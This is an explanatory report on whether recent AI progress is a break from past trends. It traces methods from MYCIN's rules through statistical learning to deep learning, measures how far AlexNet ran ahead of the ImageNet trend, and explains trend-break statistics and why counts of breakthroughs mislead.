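# Is recent AI progress a break from past trends? Comparing the pace of AI from the rule-based era to deep learning

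## What changed in AI between the 1990s and the 2010s?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as diagnosing an illness, translating a sentence or reading handwriting. Researchers have used very different methods since the field got its name in 1956. Many people think AI's recent progress is a break from everything before it, and they usually attribute the break to a change from rules that programmers wrote by hand in the 1990s to deep learning in the 2010s.

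Researchers moved from rule-based AI to statistical learning between the late 1980s and the 2000s, and then to deep learning between about 2009 and 2015. In rule-based AI, people write a system's knowledge down as explicit rules or logical statements. In statistical learning, an algorithm fits a model to data, but people usually still choose the features, which are the measurements of each example that the model receives. In deep learning, the algorithm learns the features too. It trains a neural network, which is made of many layers of simple, connected numerical units, on data as raw as pixels or sound.

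### How a rule-based system worked

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections and the drugs to treat them with. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes a rule that goes roughly like this: if the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye), rod-shaped, and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is fairly good evidence, of strength 0.6, that it belongs to the group bacteroides.

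The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the doctor was unsure about some of the conditions, MYCIN multiplied the 0.6 by the certainty of the least certain one, so a certainty of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.3.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal. If a rule required a fact that the program did not have, finding that fact became a new goal, which called up more rules. The program prompted the doctor for a fact only when there were no more rules to try. The doctor could then type "why" to see the rule that had led to the question, which made MYCIN easier to inspect than most later systems.

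Each rule took a lot of work to write. According to van Melle, a medical expert usually stated a piece of knowledge in English, and a programmer then turned it into code. Medical judgement was hard to express as rules at all, and MYCIN needed about 500 of them to cover one small area of medicine.

The growth in maintenance work is easiest to see in XCON, originally called R1, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check customers' orders. A typical order involved some 90 components, and the program worked out what was missing and how everything fitted together. McDermott (1981) reports in *R1* that DEC had it in regular use from January 1980. Polit, a DEC employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* in the mid-1980s that the first version had about 750 rules, and that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of outside help before they could maintain it themselves.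 By the time he wrote, the program had 2,500 rules, and he thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any such system. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) estimated in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half the rules changed every year, which comes to some 3,100 changes a year for a program that only configured computers. XCON still worked well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was designing a new rule language to cope.

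Expert systems were capable enough at their chosen tasks, but they failed to spread because developers had to pay for the knowledge again with every new task. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that they could not learn and were brittle, giving unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. Several companies tried to sell the reasoning engine without any rules, but found little demand because the rules were the expensive part. Cyc, the most ambitious project of this kind, set out to write down common sense. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, remark that everyone in AI admired Cyc but nobody used it.

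### From rules to statistics

Speech researchers had found a way around the rules early. Their main tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states (roughly, the sounds that the speaker means to make) of which the microphone picks up only noisy traces. Two sets of probabilities define the model: how likely each state is to follow each other state, and how likely each state is to produce a given stretch of signal. An algorithm estimates both from recorded speech. Given a new recording A, the recogniser looks for the sequence of words W that makes

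P(W) × P(A | W)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability of those words occurring in the language at all, and the second is the probability that someone saying them would produce that recording. Nobody has to write a rule about how English sounds.

In 1988 a group at IBM published a translation method based on the same idea. To translate a French sentence F, the method looks for the English sentence E with the highest P(E) × P(F | E). P(E), estimated from counts in English text, keeps the output fluent, and P(F | E), estimated from counts in sentences that people have already translated, keeps it faithful to the French. The method needs a large collection of existing translations instead of the dictionaries and grammars that linguists write for a rule-based translator.

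*Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, by Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, traces the change through some 12,500 papers on language processing from 1978 to 2006. They used a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each year's writing belongs to each topic. Probabilistic methods began to rise around 1988. Of the ten papers from that year most strongly tied to the new methods, six dealt with speech or came from people who had already published on it, which suggests that speech researchers introduced the methods to the field. Statistical translation later displaced the older kind, and work on meaning and understanding fell steeply until about 2001. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) recall very few statistical papers at the field's main conference in 1990 and very few of any other sort a decade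 later. The count by Hall and colleagues independently supports this account, which is useful because Church and Liberman belong to the generation that brought statistics in and may have simplified the story.

Outside language, the most representative method of the period was the support vector machine, introduced in 1992. It represents each example as a point in space, with one coordinate per feature, and finds the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest gap on either side. Its training problem is convex, meaning that any solution that small steps cannot improve is the best possible one. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Support vector machines also did very well on the small datasets that most researchers had.

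### One digit, three ways to read it

Suppose a program has to read a handwritten digit from a grid of grey pixels.

To write a rule-based program that recognizes handwritten digits, a programmer would describe the shape of each digit. For example, one closed loop above another is an 8, and a closed loop on top of a single stroke is a 9. But some people don't quite close the loop of a 9, and others put a bar through their 7s, so the programmer would need another rule for each of these variations.

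With statistical learning, the programmer chooses what to measure in an image instead of describing each digit. The program might count the loops, compare height with width, and record how much ink falls in each part of the grid. Every image becomes a short list of numbers, and a support vector machine learns from thousands of labelled examples which combinations indicate a 9. An unclosed loop changes one number among many, so it need not lead to a wrong answer. But the system can use only what somebody thought to measure. Church and Liberman quote the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who remembers a whole literature on which features to extract from written digits, and separate work on the features for telling a chair from a table.

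A deep network that recognizes digits takes raw pixels as input. Training strengthens whatever helps the network identify the digit correctly, so its early layers come to respond to edges and parts of strokes, and its later layers to larger shapes. A network trained by the same procedure on pictures of chairs and tables will learn to tell them apart.

In 1989, LeCun trained a neural network at Bell Labs to read digits from US Postal Service zip codes, and banks later used the technique to read the amounts on cheques. This doesn't fit the usual chronology, because learned features were applied to this task three years before the support vector machine appeared.

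### Old ideas, late success

Other parts of deep learning are about as old. These are the main method advances, that is, new techniques for building AI, with the years that people usually give for them:

| Year | Method advance | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Backpropagation | A practical way to train networks of several layers |
| 1989 | Convolutional network | Small pattern detectors that slide across the whole image |
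| 1997 | LSTM (long short-term memory) | A memory cell that carries information across long sequences |
| 2012 | AlexNet | A large convolutional network, trained on graphics chips, that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
| 2017 | Transformer | Layers that relate every word of a passage directly to the others and that train quickly on parallel hardware |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Language models that learn, largely by reinforcement (reward for successful attempts), to work through intermediate steps before answering |

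Backpropagation is the one that all the others depend on. It compares the network's output with the right answer, measures the error E, and then works back from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much E would change if each connection weight w changed a little. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

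where η sets the size of the step. Even 1986 is a late date for this. Cardon and colleagues note that Seppo Linnainmaa had formulated the method in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974. The 1986 paper made it famous, by showing that networks of several layers could learn things that a well-known critique of 1969 had used to dismiss simpler ones.

Half of the table predates 2000, followed by a gap of fifteen years. Neural networks were out of favour for most of that gap. Between about 1995 and 2007, their supporters had little money and conferences rejected their papers. One computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that five laboratories in the world knew how to train such networks and that his own could not do it.

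Limited computing power was one thing holding neural networks back. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, recalls in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that as a student in 1990 he wrote a thesis on spreading the training of a neural network over many processors, believing that 64 of them would make a real difference. He later estimated that the field needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and got it from around 2008. The estimate is loose, but 64 processors were clearly far too few. Graphics chips helped. In 2008 one team used them to run certain learning algorithms up to 72.6 times faster than the best version for an ordinary processor.

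In 2012 AlexNet beat the rest of the ImageNet field by roughly ten percentage points. An anonymous researcher told Cardon and colleagues that someone publicly asked LeCun whether the winning network was fundamentally different from his own of the 1980s, and he answered that it was exactly the same. The story is second-hand, and the answer flattered LeCun's own work. AlexNet did contain newer techniques, including a simpler kind of unit that made deep networks easier to train, but its design was recognisably that of the 1989 work.

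Deep learning's success spread quickly to other fields, though not to all of them at once. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, reported that same autumn on gains in speech recognition and on a contest to find promising drug molecules, which a group of students won with software that had no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. Progress in language was slower. Nautilus' *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* described the gains there as modest compared with those in speech and object recognition, where error rates had suddenly dropped by 25 or 50 percent. By 2021 deep learning had spread to the slower fields as well, and AI100's expert panel, in *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, named machine learning, "especially deep learning", as the core technology behind most of AI's visible advances.

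### What counts of papers show

Two studies have tried to date the changes across AI as a whole.

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), an MIT Technology Review article, analyzes the abstract of every paper posted from 1993 to November 2018 in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Machine learning displaced hand-written knowledge in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Among the hundred most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" gained the most. Neural networks took off only in the early 2010s, after two decades of steady competition with support vector machines, Bayesian networks (which represent how some facts make others more or less probable) and evolutionary algorithms (which develop solutions through variation and selection). These findings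 fit the two-shift chronology well.

The sample has weaknesses, some of which Hao points out. It starts in 1993, when the first shift was already under way in language processing, and it covers only a fraction of each year's work. By Dean's figures, the archive's machine-learning categories also received more than 32 times as many papers in 2018 as in 2009, so the people posting in the early years may not have been typical of the field.

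Hao also forecast from the data that the era of deep learning might soon end, because a different technique had dominated each decade since the 1950s. That era has not ended. Senator counted the papers at AAAI, a leading AI conference, that mentioned large language models in their titles, and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Those models are deep networks, and nearly all of them are transformers.

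In a larger study, Cardon and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of scientific journals and conferences, and collected 65,522 publications on symbolic AI (rules, logic, expert systems) and 106,278 on neural networks. They then compared how much older work each set cited each year. Symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks from the mid-1990s on.

That is odd, since neural-network researchers remember being marginalized in the mid-1990s. The study's counting method probably explains much of the discrepancy. The curve tracks cited works, and the citing papers were collected in 2018, after deep learning had boomed. Recent citations of the 1997 LSTM article therefore make 1997 look like a better year for neural networks than it felt at the time. Neither list of search terms includes support vector machines, hidden Markov models or Bayesian networks,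 so the study misses most of statistical learning, and the field appears to have moved directly from rules to neural networks. Hao's smaller sample is the better guide to when the two shifts happened.

### Where "rule-based 1990s, deep learning 2010s" goes wrong

Rule-based AI peaked in the 1980s. Senator found that expert systems dropped out of the paper titles at AAAI's research conference between 1989 and 1996. They lasted longer in practical use. At a sister conference for working applications, the word "expert" appeared in eight of 21 titles in 1991 and one of 17 in 1995. The decade's most famous machine, IBM's Deep Blue, fits the idea of a rule-based 1990s better than the decade's research does. It beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and judging them largely by chess knowledge that people had put in by hand. But by then speech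 recognition already relied on statistical methods, language processing was moving to them, and a neural network was reading cheques.

The label "deep learning era" fits the later 2010s better than the earlier part of the decade. In 2011, the standard way to recognise objects in photographs still relied on features that people had designed, and deep learning took several more years to become the standard approach to translation. Some of its best-known successes also used older methods. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, a technique from the earliest days of AI.

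Comparing the 1990s with the 2010s mostly means comparing early statistical learning with early deep learning. Two changes of method could have sped AI up, one starting around 1988 and the other around 2009. Neither reached speech, vision and language all in the same year.

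## What would count as a break from the trend?

AI researchers have changed their main method twice, from rules to statistical learning and then to deep learning. But a new method may only keep progress going at its old rate, so these changes don't establish whether the pace also changed. People who call recent AI a break from the past can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Suppose the best system scores 10 on some test in year 1, and the record rises by 2 points a year. In year 5, researchers adopt a new method. The scores might then continue in any of these ways:

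| | Year 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, same trend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Level jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 23 | 28 | 33 |

New methods in technology often leave the trend unchanged. Engineers laid copper cables across the Atlantic until about 1980 and optical fibre after that. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technical progress over several thousand years, found no large jump in the total capacity of those cables between 1956 and 2018.

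A level jump is a sudden gain worth several years of earlier progress. In the table, the score in year 5 is 10 points above the expected 18, a lead of five years at the old rate. The old rate then resumes, so the lead stays at five years. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years.

In a slope change, the rate itself changes, here from 2 points a year to 5. For example, the number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the invention of the printing press it was doubling every 43.

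In year 8, the level jump and the slope change give almost the same score, 34 and 33, so one impressive result can't show which has happened. By year 20, though, they would give 58 and 93.

Real data can contain both at once, and statisticians have a standard equation for separating them, which *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* applies to 190 published series:

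score = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

T is the time of the change, and D is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The old trend is a + b × t. The level jump is c, and the change in slope is d. In the table, c is 10 and d is 0 for the level jump, c is 0 and d is 3 for the slope change, and both are 0 when only the method changes. A trend break requires at least one of c and d to be clearly different from 0.

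### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, examined how often technologies make sudden leaps to get a baseline for what to expect from AI. It measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate, so that it could compare technologies as different as ships and explosives.

AI Impacts (2019) describes the procedure. A researcher picks a metric, decides how far back the relevant trend goes, and decides whether it looks like a straight line or an exponential. The old rate is the average progress per year between the first and last points of that stretch. For each new record, the calculation is then

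size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ old rate − years since the last value

If a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts treats ten years as the threshold for a substantial jump and a hundred for a large one. A jump is "robust" if a researcher also judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

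Across 38 trends, the group found ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century's progress, and 53 that caused smaller or less robust ones. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful.

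Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust jump. The 32% is better read as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in general than as an estimate, because the group went looking for them. It took suggestions from Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched image results for abrupt-looking graphs. Grace calls much of the data somewhat unreliable, though she would be surprised if corrections moved more than three events on or off the list of ten. Only two of the trends concerned AI, in image recognition and chess, and neither had a jump of ten years.

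Some of the jumps came from steady progress that the metric didn't measure. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one made the trip in 1919. That flight was about 350 years ahead of the trend that ships had set for carrying military loads. AI records can jump for the same reason. A program that gets steadily better at mathematics will still go, in a single day, from having proved no famous conjecture to having proved one.

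A measure that starts at zero is even worse, because any first success is then infinitely many years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) excludes such cases. That is reasonable, but it means the method is of little use for lists of AI "firsts".

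Fifteen of the project's 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before it jumped in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace presents this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but it may be the project's most useful finding for AI. If the pattern holds, a jump is a reason to check whether the rate of progress has also changed.

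### How far ahead of its time was AlexNet?

The usual example of a jump in AI is AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs, and the systems then had to name the object in new photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each system could make five guesses per image, and the top-5 error is the share of images for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning top-5 errors as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012.

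The old rate was 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet improved on the 2011 winner by 9.4 points, which is 3.9 years of progress at that rate. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was about 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

Percentage points are a questionable unit for this, because going from 50% to 49% is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%. On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional cuts count equally, so halving the error is always the same amount of progress. Another option is to invert the error, which gives the number of images a system labels per mistake. AlexNet's lead grows on both:

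| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Old yearly gain | AlexNet's gain | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of error | 3.339 | 3.250 | 2.797 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

These figures agree with AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, which rounds them to 3, 4 and 6 years. All three are below ten years, so AI Impacts does not classify AlexNet as a substantial jump.

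That verdict is weaker than it looks, because the "old trend" is based on the difference between just two contests. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The test also differed somewhat from year to year. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012.

The new categories did not create the jump, which also appears when methods are compared on the 2010 test images alone. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports that the best error on those images was 28.2% in the 2010 contest, 25.7% for a method published in 2011, and 17.0% for AlexNet. The same arithmetic puts AlexNet 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years ahead, depending on the scale.

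The choice of old trend makes much more difference. AlexNet's closest rival in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. If the old trend is each year's best result without a deep network, error fell by only 2 points from 2010 to 2012. At 1 point a year, AlexNet's 9.8-point lead over that rival equals almost ten years of progress. On the logarithmic scale it equals about 13 years, and on the inverse scale about 17. The dog breeds probably made the 2012 test harder, so the older methods may have been improving by more than 1 point a year. Still, defensible choices put the same result anywhere from 2.5 to 17 years ahead of trend.

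Only a longer run of contests before 2012 would narrow that range, and there wasn't one. More test images would not help, because the 100,000 used already let Russakovsky and colleagues place AlexNet's error between 16.0% and 16.8% with 99.9% confidence.

Whether the slope also changed depends on how the fall in error is measured. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. From 2012 to 2017 the error fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points a year, only slightly faster than the 2.4 before AlexNet. By that measure, image recognition made one jump and then returned to its old pace. But proportionally, the slope changed a great deal, because the error shrank by about a third a year after 2012, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011.

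The proportional fall in error is the better measure here. Error can't go below zero, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as systems approach perfection, however fast the field is moving. But deep learning may not explain all of the faster rate, because participation also grew. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, against 21 in the previous three years combined.

### Testing for a change of slope

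To test for a change in slope, a researcher fits one straight line to the whole series, then fits separate lines before and after a possible break, and compares the errors of the two models. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have four adjustable numbers (two starting levels and two slopes) instead of two. The extra numbers also let them fit noise, so the test has to penalize the two-line model for having them.

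The classic way to do this is the Chow test. Let E₁ be the sum of squared misses for one line, E₂ the same sum for two lines, and n the number of data points. The test computes

F = [(E₁ − E₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [E₂ ÷ (n − 4)]

The numerator of F is the improvement in fit per extra adjustable number, and the denominator estimates the noise that remains. A large F means the second line improves the fit by more than noise alone usually would.

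The scores 10, 13, 13, 17, 18, 24, 27 and 33 are the slope-change row of the first table with up to a point of noise added. Fitting one line to them gives E₁ = 23.9, and fitting two lines, split after year 5, gives E₂ = 4.3, so F is 9.1. If the researcher had picked that date in advance and the noise followed a bell curve, an unbroken trend would produce an F this large only about 3% of the time, so the break would be significant by the usual 5% standard.

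But if the researcher tried all three splits that leave at least three points on each side and reported the best, the probability of getting such a high F by chance could be almost 10%, because each split is another opportunity for a high F. The example was built with a real break, but eight data points are too few to establish it when the date isn't fixed in advance.

Economists have had this problem even with far longer series. In the lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) searched about fifty years of quarterly US economic output for a break. Standard tables, already adjusted for the search, gave a 0.8% probability of a result this strong arising by chance. A simulation better suited to limited data gave 10.6%, which is not statistically significant. Hansen warns that the standard search test finds far too many breaks in small samples.

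Another safeguard is to test both models on data they were not fitted to. In the example, a single line fitted to only the first seven scores predicts 28.6 for year 8. Two lines fitted to the same scores, with the best split now after year 4, predict 32. The actual score is 33. One success proves little, but if the two-line model kept predicting better year after year, it would be hard to dismiss as a fit to noise.

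All of this requires enough data on both sides of the break. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* points out that estimating a slope requires at least two measurements on each side. With exactly two, the line fits both points perfectly, so there are no errors from which to estimate the noise. There were only two ImageNet winners before AlexNet, so no statistical test can establish that the slope changed in 2012.

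Recent breaks are also hard to detect, even though they matter most for forecasts. Hansen advises searching only the middle 70% of a series, since estimates near either end are misleading. More frequent data helps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. In simulated data, its method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress about three months after the doubling began. This is encouraging if real models improve about as regularly as the simulated ones.

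In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a full version of the test on real models. They measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate, fixed program did the coding. Their main metric is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. They tried a break at every release date that had at least three models on each side, and compared the highest F with the highest F from each of 3,000 artificial series that had no break.

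The strongest candidate for a break was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months afterwards. Fewer than one in a thousand of the artificial series produced such a high F. The exact date is less certain, because when Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell on that day in 48% of cases and mostly at nearby releases in the rest. The new doubling time could plausibly be anything from 1.7 to 5 months. These results are good evidence that the trend changed around the end of 2025, at least on these eight tasks.

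### How a break can appear or disappear

A quantity that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. The last step adds 32, more than the 31 gained in all the years before. The growth seems to take off at the end on an ordinary graph, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Steady exponential growth has this pattern at every point in its history, so the last few years could have brought more progress than the previous thirty without any break in the trend.

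Conversely, what looks like a jump can turn out to fit a curve that was already bending upwards. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which steepens so quickly that it reaches infinity at a definite date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola fits the old data well, but it implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, so a good fit to past data doesn't guarantee that a curve makes sense.

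The same choice affects forecasts of AI. The research organisation METR tracks models by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It fits an exponential curve to the results. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits S-shaped curves to the same kind of data and concludes that progress will soon level off without a new breakthrough. Jaffe and Sherburn's results showed no sign of levelling off by October, though their test measures something different.

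Whether progress counts as a break from the trend depends as much on the dates chosen as on the shape of the curve. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, and then by 164 miles per hour a year. Against one straight trend through the whole history, no record was more than ten years ahead. If the same history is divided into separate trends, it has four jumps, each equal to 12 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate. The choice of end date can also change the result. After AlexNet, the winning ImageNet error fell by 4.9 percentage points a year if the series stops in 2014, which is twice the old rate, but by 2.8 points a year if it continues to 2017.

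Whether a development counts as a break also depends on the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the delivery time of short messages about 2,000 years ahead of trend, since the alternative was a ship that took over a week. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Measured by the delivery time of long reports, there was no break in 1858.

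Jaffe and Sherburn's results also depend on the measure. Besides computing time, they compared each model's final score with the best expert's, ignoring how long the model took. This measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout, and the test for a break was not significant. An unbroken trend would give a result that strong 12% of the time. Both measures cover the same models and tasks. They likely differ because scores rise quickly at the start of a run and then flatten out, so a model that finishes only slightly higher may have passed the expert's final score much earlier.

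## Were there more breakthroughs in recent years than in the thirty before?

The last few years probably brought more AI achievements, meaning things an AI system did for the first time, than the thirty years before them, but probably not more advances in method. Some people argue that having more breakthroughs in recent years shows that AI has broken with its past. The larger number of achievements doesn't establish a break in the trend, because steady growth would also produce it.

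### What people have actually claimed

The thirty-year comparison is mostly a saying with no particular author. Attributed statements tend to be vaguer, and they are not all about the same thing.

*The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015* (Mallah, 2015) reported that people in the field agreed progress was "accelerating year by year". It added that most new work built on work from earlier the same year, whereas other fields cite papers from decades back. It was published two years before the transformer, so the feeling that AI has just sped up is older than the systems people now cite as proof of it.

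The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) describes progress as slow until recent years "compared to today's standards", and as accelerating rapidly over the past decade. Earlier progress looks slow by current standards in anything that grows, whenever the comparison is made.

Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT, told Thought Economics that the advances of the past five years show that AI is one of the major technology events of the last several centuries. His claim is about AI's importance, which could be enormous even if progress had been steady.

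Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) did not count breakthroughs in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*. They remark that people usually tell AI's history as a long preamble followed by a revolution from around 2012. They suspect the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and they doubt that benchmark curves can settle it. A count of breakthroughs wouldn't settle it either, since a field with more people and money can produce more of them without getting any better at it.

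### One breakthrough or hundreds?

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google in China, gave the lowest count on record. At an event in October 2018 he said that AI had had a single breakthrough in its seventy years, deep learning. As Quartz reported, he called the systems that diagnose cancer or beat people at Go "mere applications" of it, and he didn't expect a flood of further discoveries. (He also put chess among the applications, although Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997 without deep learning.)

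By Lee's count, the popular claim was true when he spoke in 2018. The previous ten years included deep learning's success in 2012, and the thirty years before those had no breakthroughs. By the same count, the claim is false in 2026, only because 2012 now falls in the earlier thirty years rather than the last ten.

Lee was too strict in excluding the transformer and reasoning models, which are new ways of building AI even though both use deep networks. But counting them doesn't give recent years more breakthroughs than the thirty before. Of the six main method advances from 1986 to 2024, two fall in the ten years from 2017 to 2026 and three in the thirty before. If the recent period starts in 2012 instead, each period has three. A longer list might favour recent years, but the result could easily depend on how small an advance the list includes.

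AI achievements far outnumber new methods because a single method can keep producing them for years. Transformers now translate, write software and prove theorems, and each use has had its own series of firsts. Achievements can therefore multiply while new methods arrive about as often as they used to. The claim that AI has had more breakthroughs lately is unclear unless "breakthroughs" is defined as either achievements or new methods.

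### Steady growth is enough

When a quantity doubles every period, the latest period adds more than all the earlier ones combined. So if the number of breakthroughs of some kind doubles every five years, the last five years will produce more of them than the previous thirty, without any change in the rate of growth.

The general rule takes only a few steps. Let t = 0 be the moment when the "recent" period begins, and let R be the number of breakthroughs per year at that moment. If the number grows steadily at rate g, then at time t it is

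R × e^(gt)

where g is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time. Adding up this curve over the recent T years gives

(R ÷ g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

and adding it up over the thirty years before gives

(R ÷ g) × (1 − e^(−30g)).

The recent period wins when the first total is larger than the second. R ÷ g appears in both, so it cancels, and moving the 1 across leaves

e^(gT) > 2 − e^(−30g).

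R has disappeared, so it makes no difference whether the field produces three breakthroughs a year or three hundred. Only the growth rate counts:

| Doubling time | Recent years needed to beat the previous thirty |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.0 |
| 5 years | 4.9 |
| 10 years | 9.1 |
| 20 years | 14.4 |
| No growth | 30 |

When growth is fast, the answer is just under one doubling time, because e^(−30g), the rate thirty years earlier as a fraction of R, is close to zero and the condition is nearly e^(gT) > 2.

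The claim about the last ten years therefore implies only that breakthroughs have, on average, been doubling every eleven years or faster. If they had been doing so since the 1950s, the claim would have been equally true in 1995. It is evidence of a break only if the recent period is much shorter than the earlier doubling time, which would have to be measured.

### Lists that get longer towards the present

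Counts of AI breakthroughs are widely shared. For example, *AI innovation acceleration over time*, from the newsletter 42neurons, gives 3 breakthroughs for 1950, 204 for 2022 and 420 for 2024, and concludes that the field is growing exponentially. It doesn't define a breakthrough or make clear whether the figures are yearly or running totals.

If the figures are running totals, which seems more likely, they don't fit a single exponential. The total doubled about every 12 years from 1950 to 2022, then doubled in just under two years from 2022 to 2024. That would be a sharp increase in the growth rate, provided "breakthrough" meant the same thing throughout.

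There probably were not more breakthroughs in recent years than in the thirty before. The newsletter credits the European Commission and Epoch AI, a research organisation with a large database of AI models. Epoch calls models "notable", not "breakthroughs". A model can qualify by improving on the best result on a recognised benchmark, by collecting more than 1,000 citations, by being historically important, or by having a great many users. These rules are sensible for a database used to study trends in computing power or cost, but much too generous for counting breakthroughs. As the industry grows, models can set records on more benchmarks, and more papers reach 1,000 citations because there are more researchers. A chatbot can qualify through its popularity alone. The list would therefore get longer even if nobody had a new idea.

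Recency bias also distorts lists of milestones, because people remember recent events better than old ones. Suppose a field produces exactly ten breakthroughs every year, but half of those still on people's lists drop off each decade. The lists would then include about 72 breakthroughs from the last ten years and only 63 from the thirty before, so the popular claim would seem true even though the field never sped up.

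Forgetting makes real growth look faster in the same way. If breakthroughs double every ten years, and people also forget half of them every ten years, the number of breakthroughs will seem to double every five. We can detect this by comparing lists made at different times. If a list from 2010 has many more entries for the 2000s than a list from 2026, the later list understates the past.

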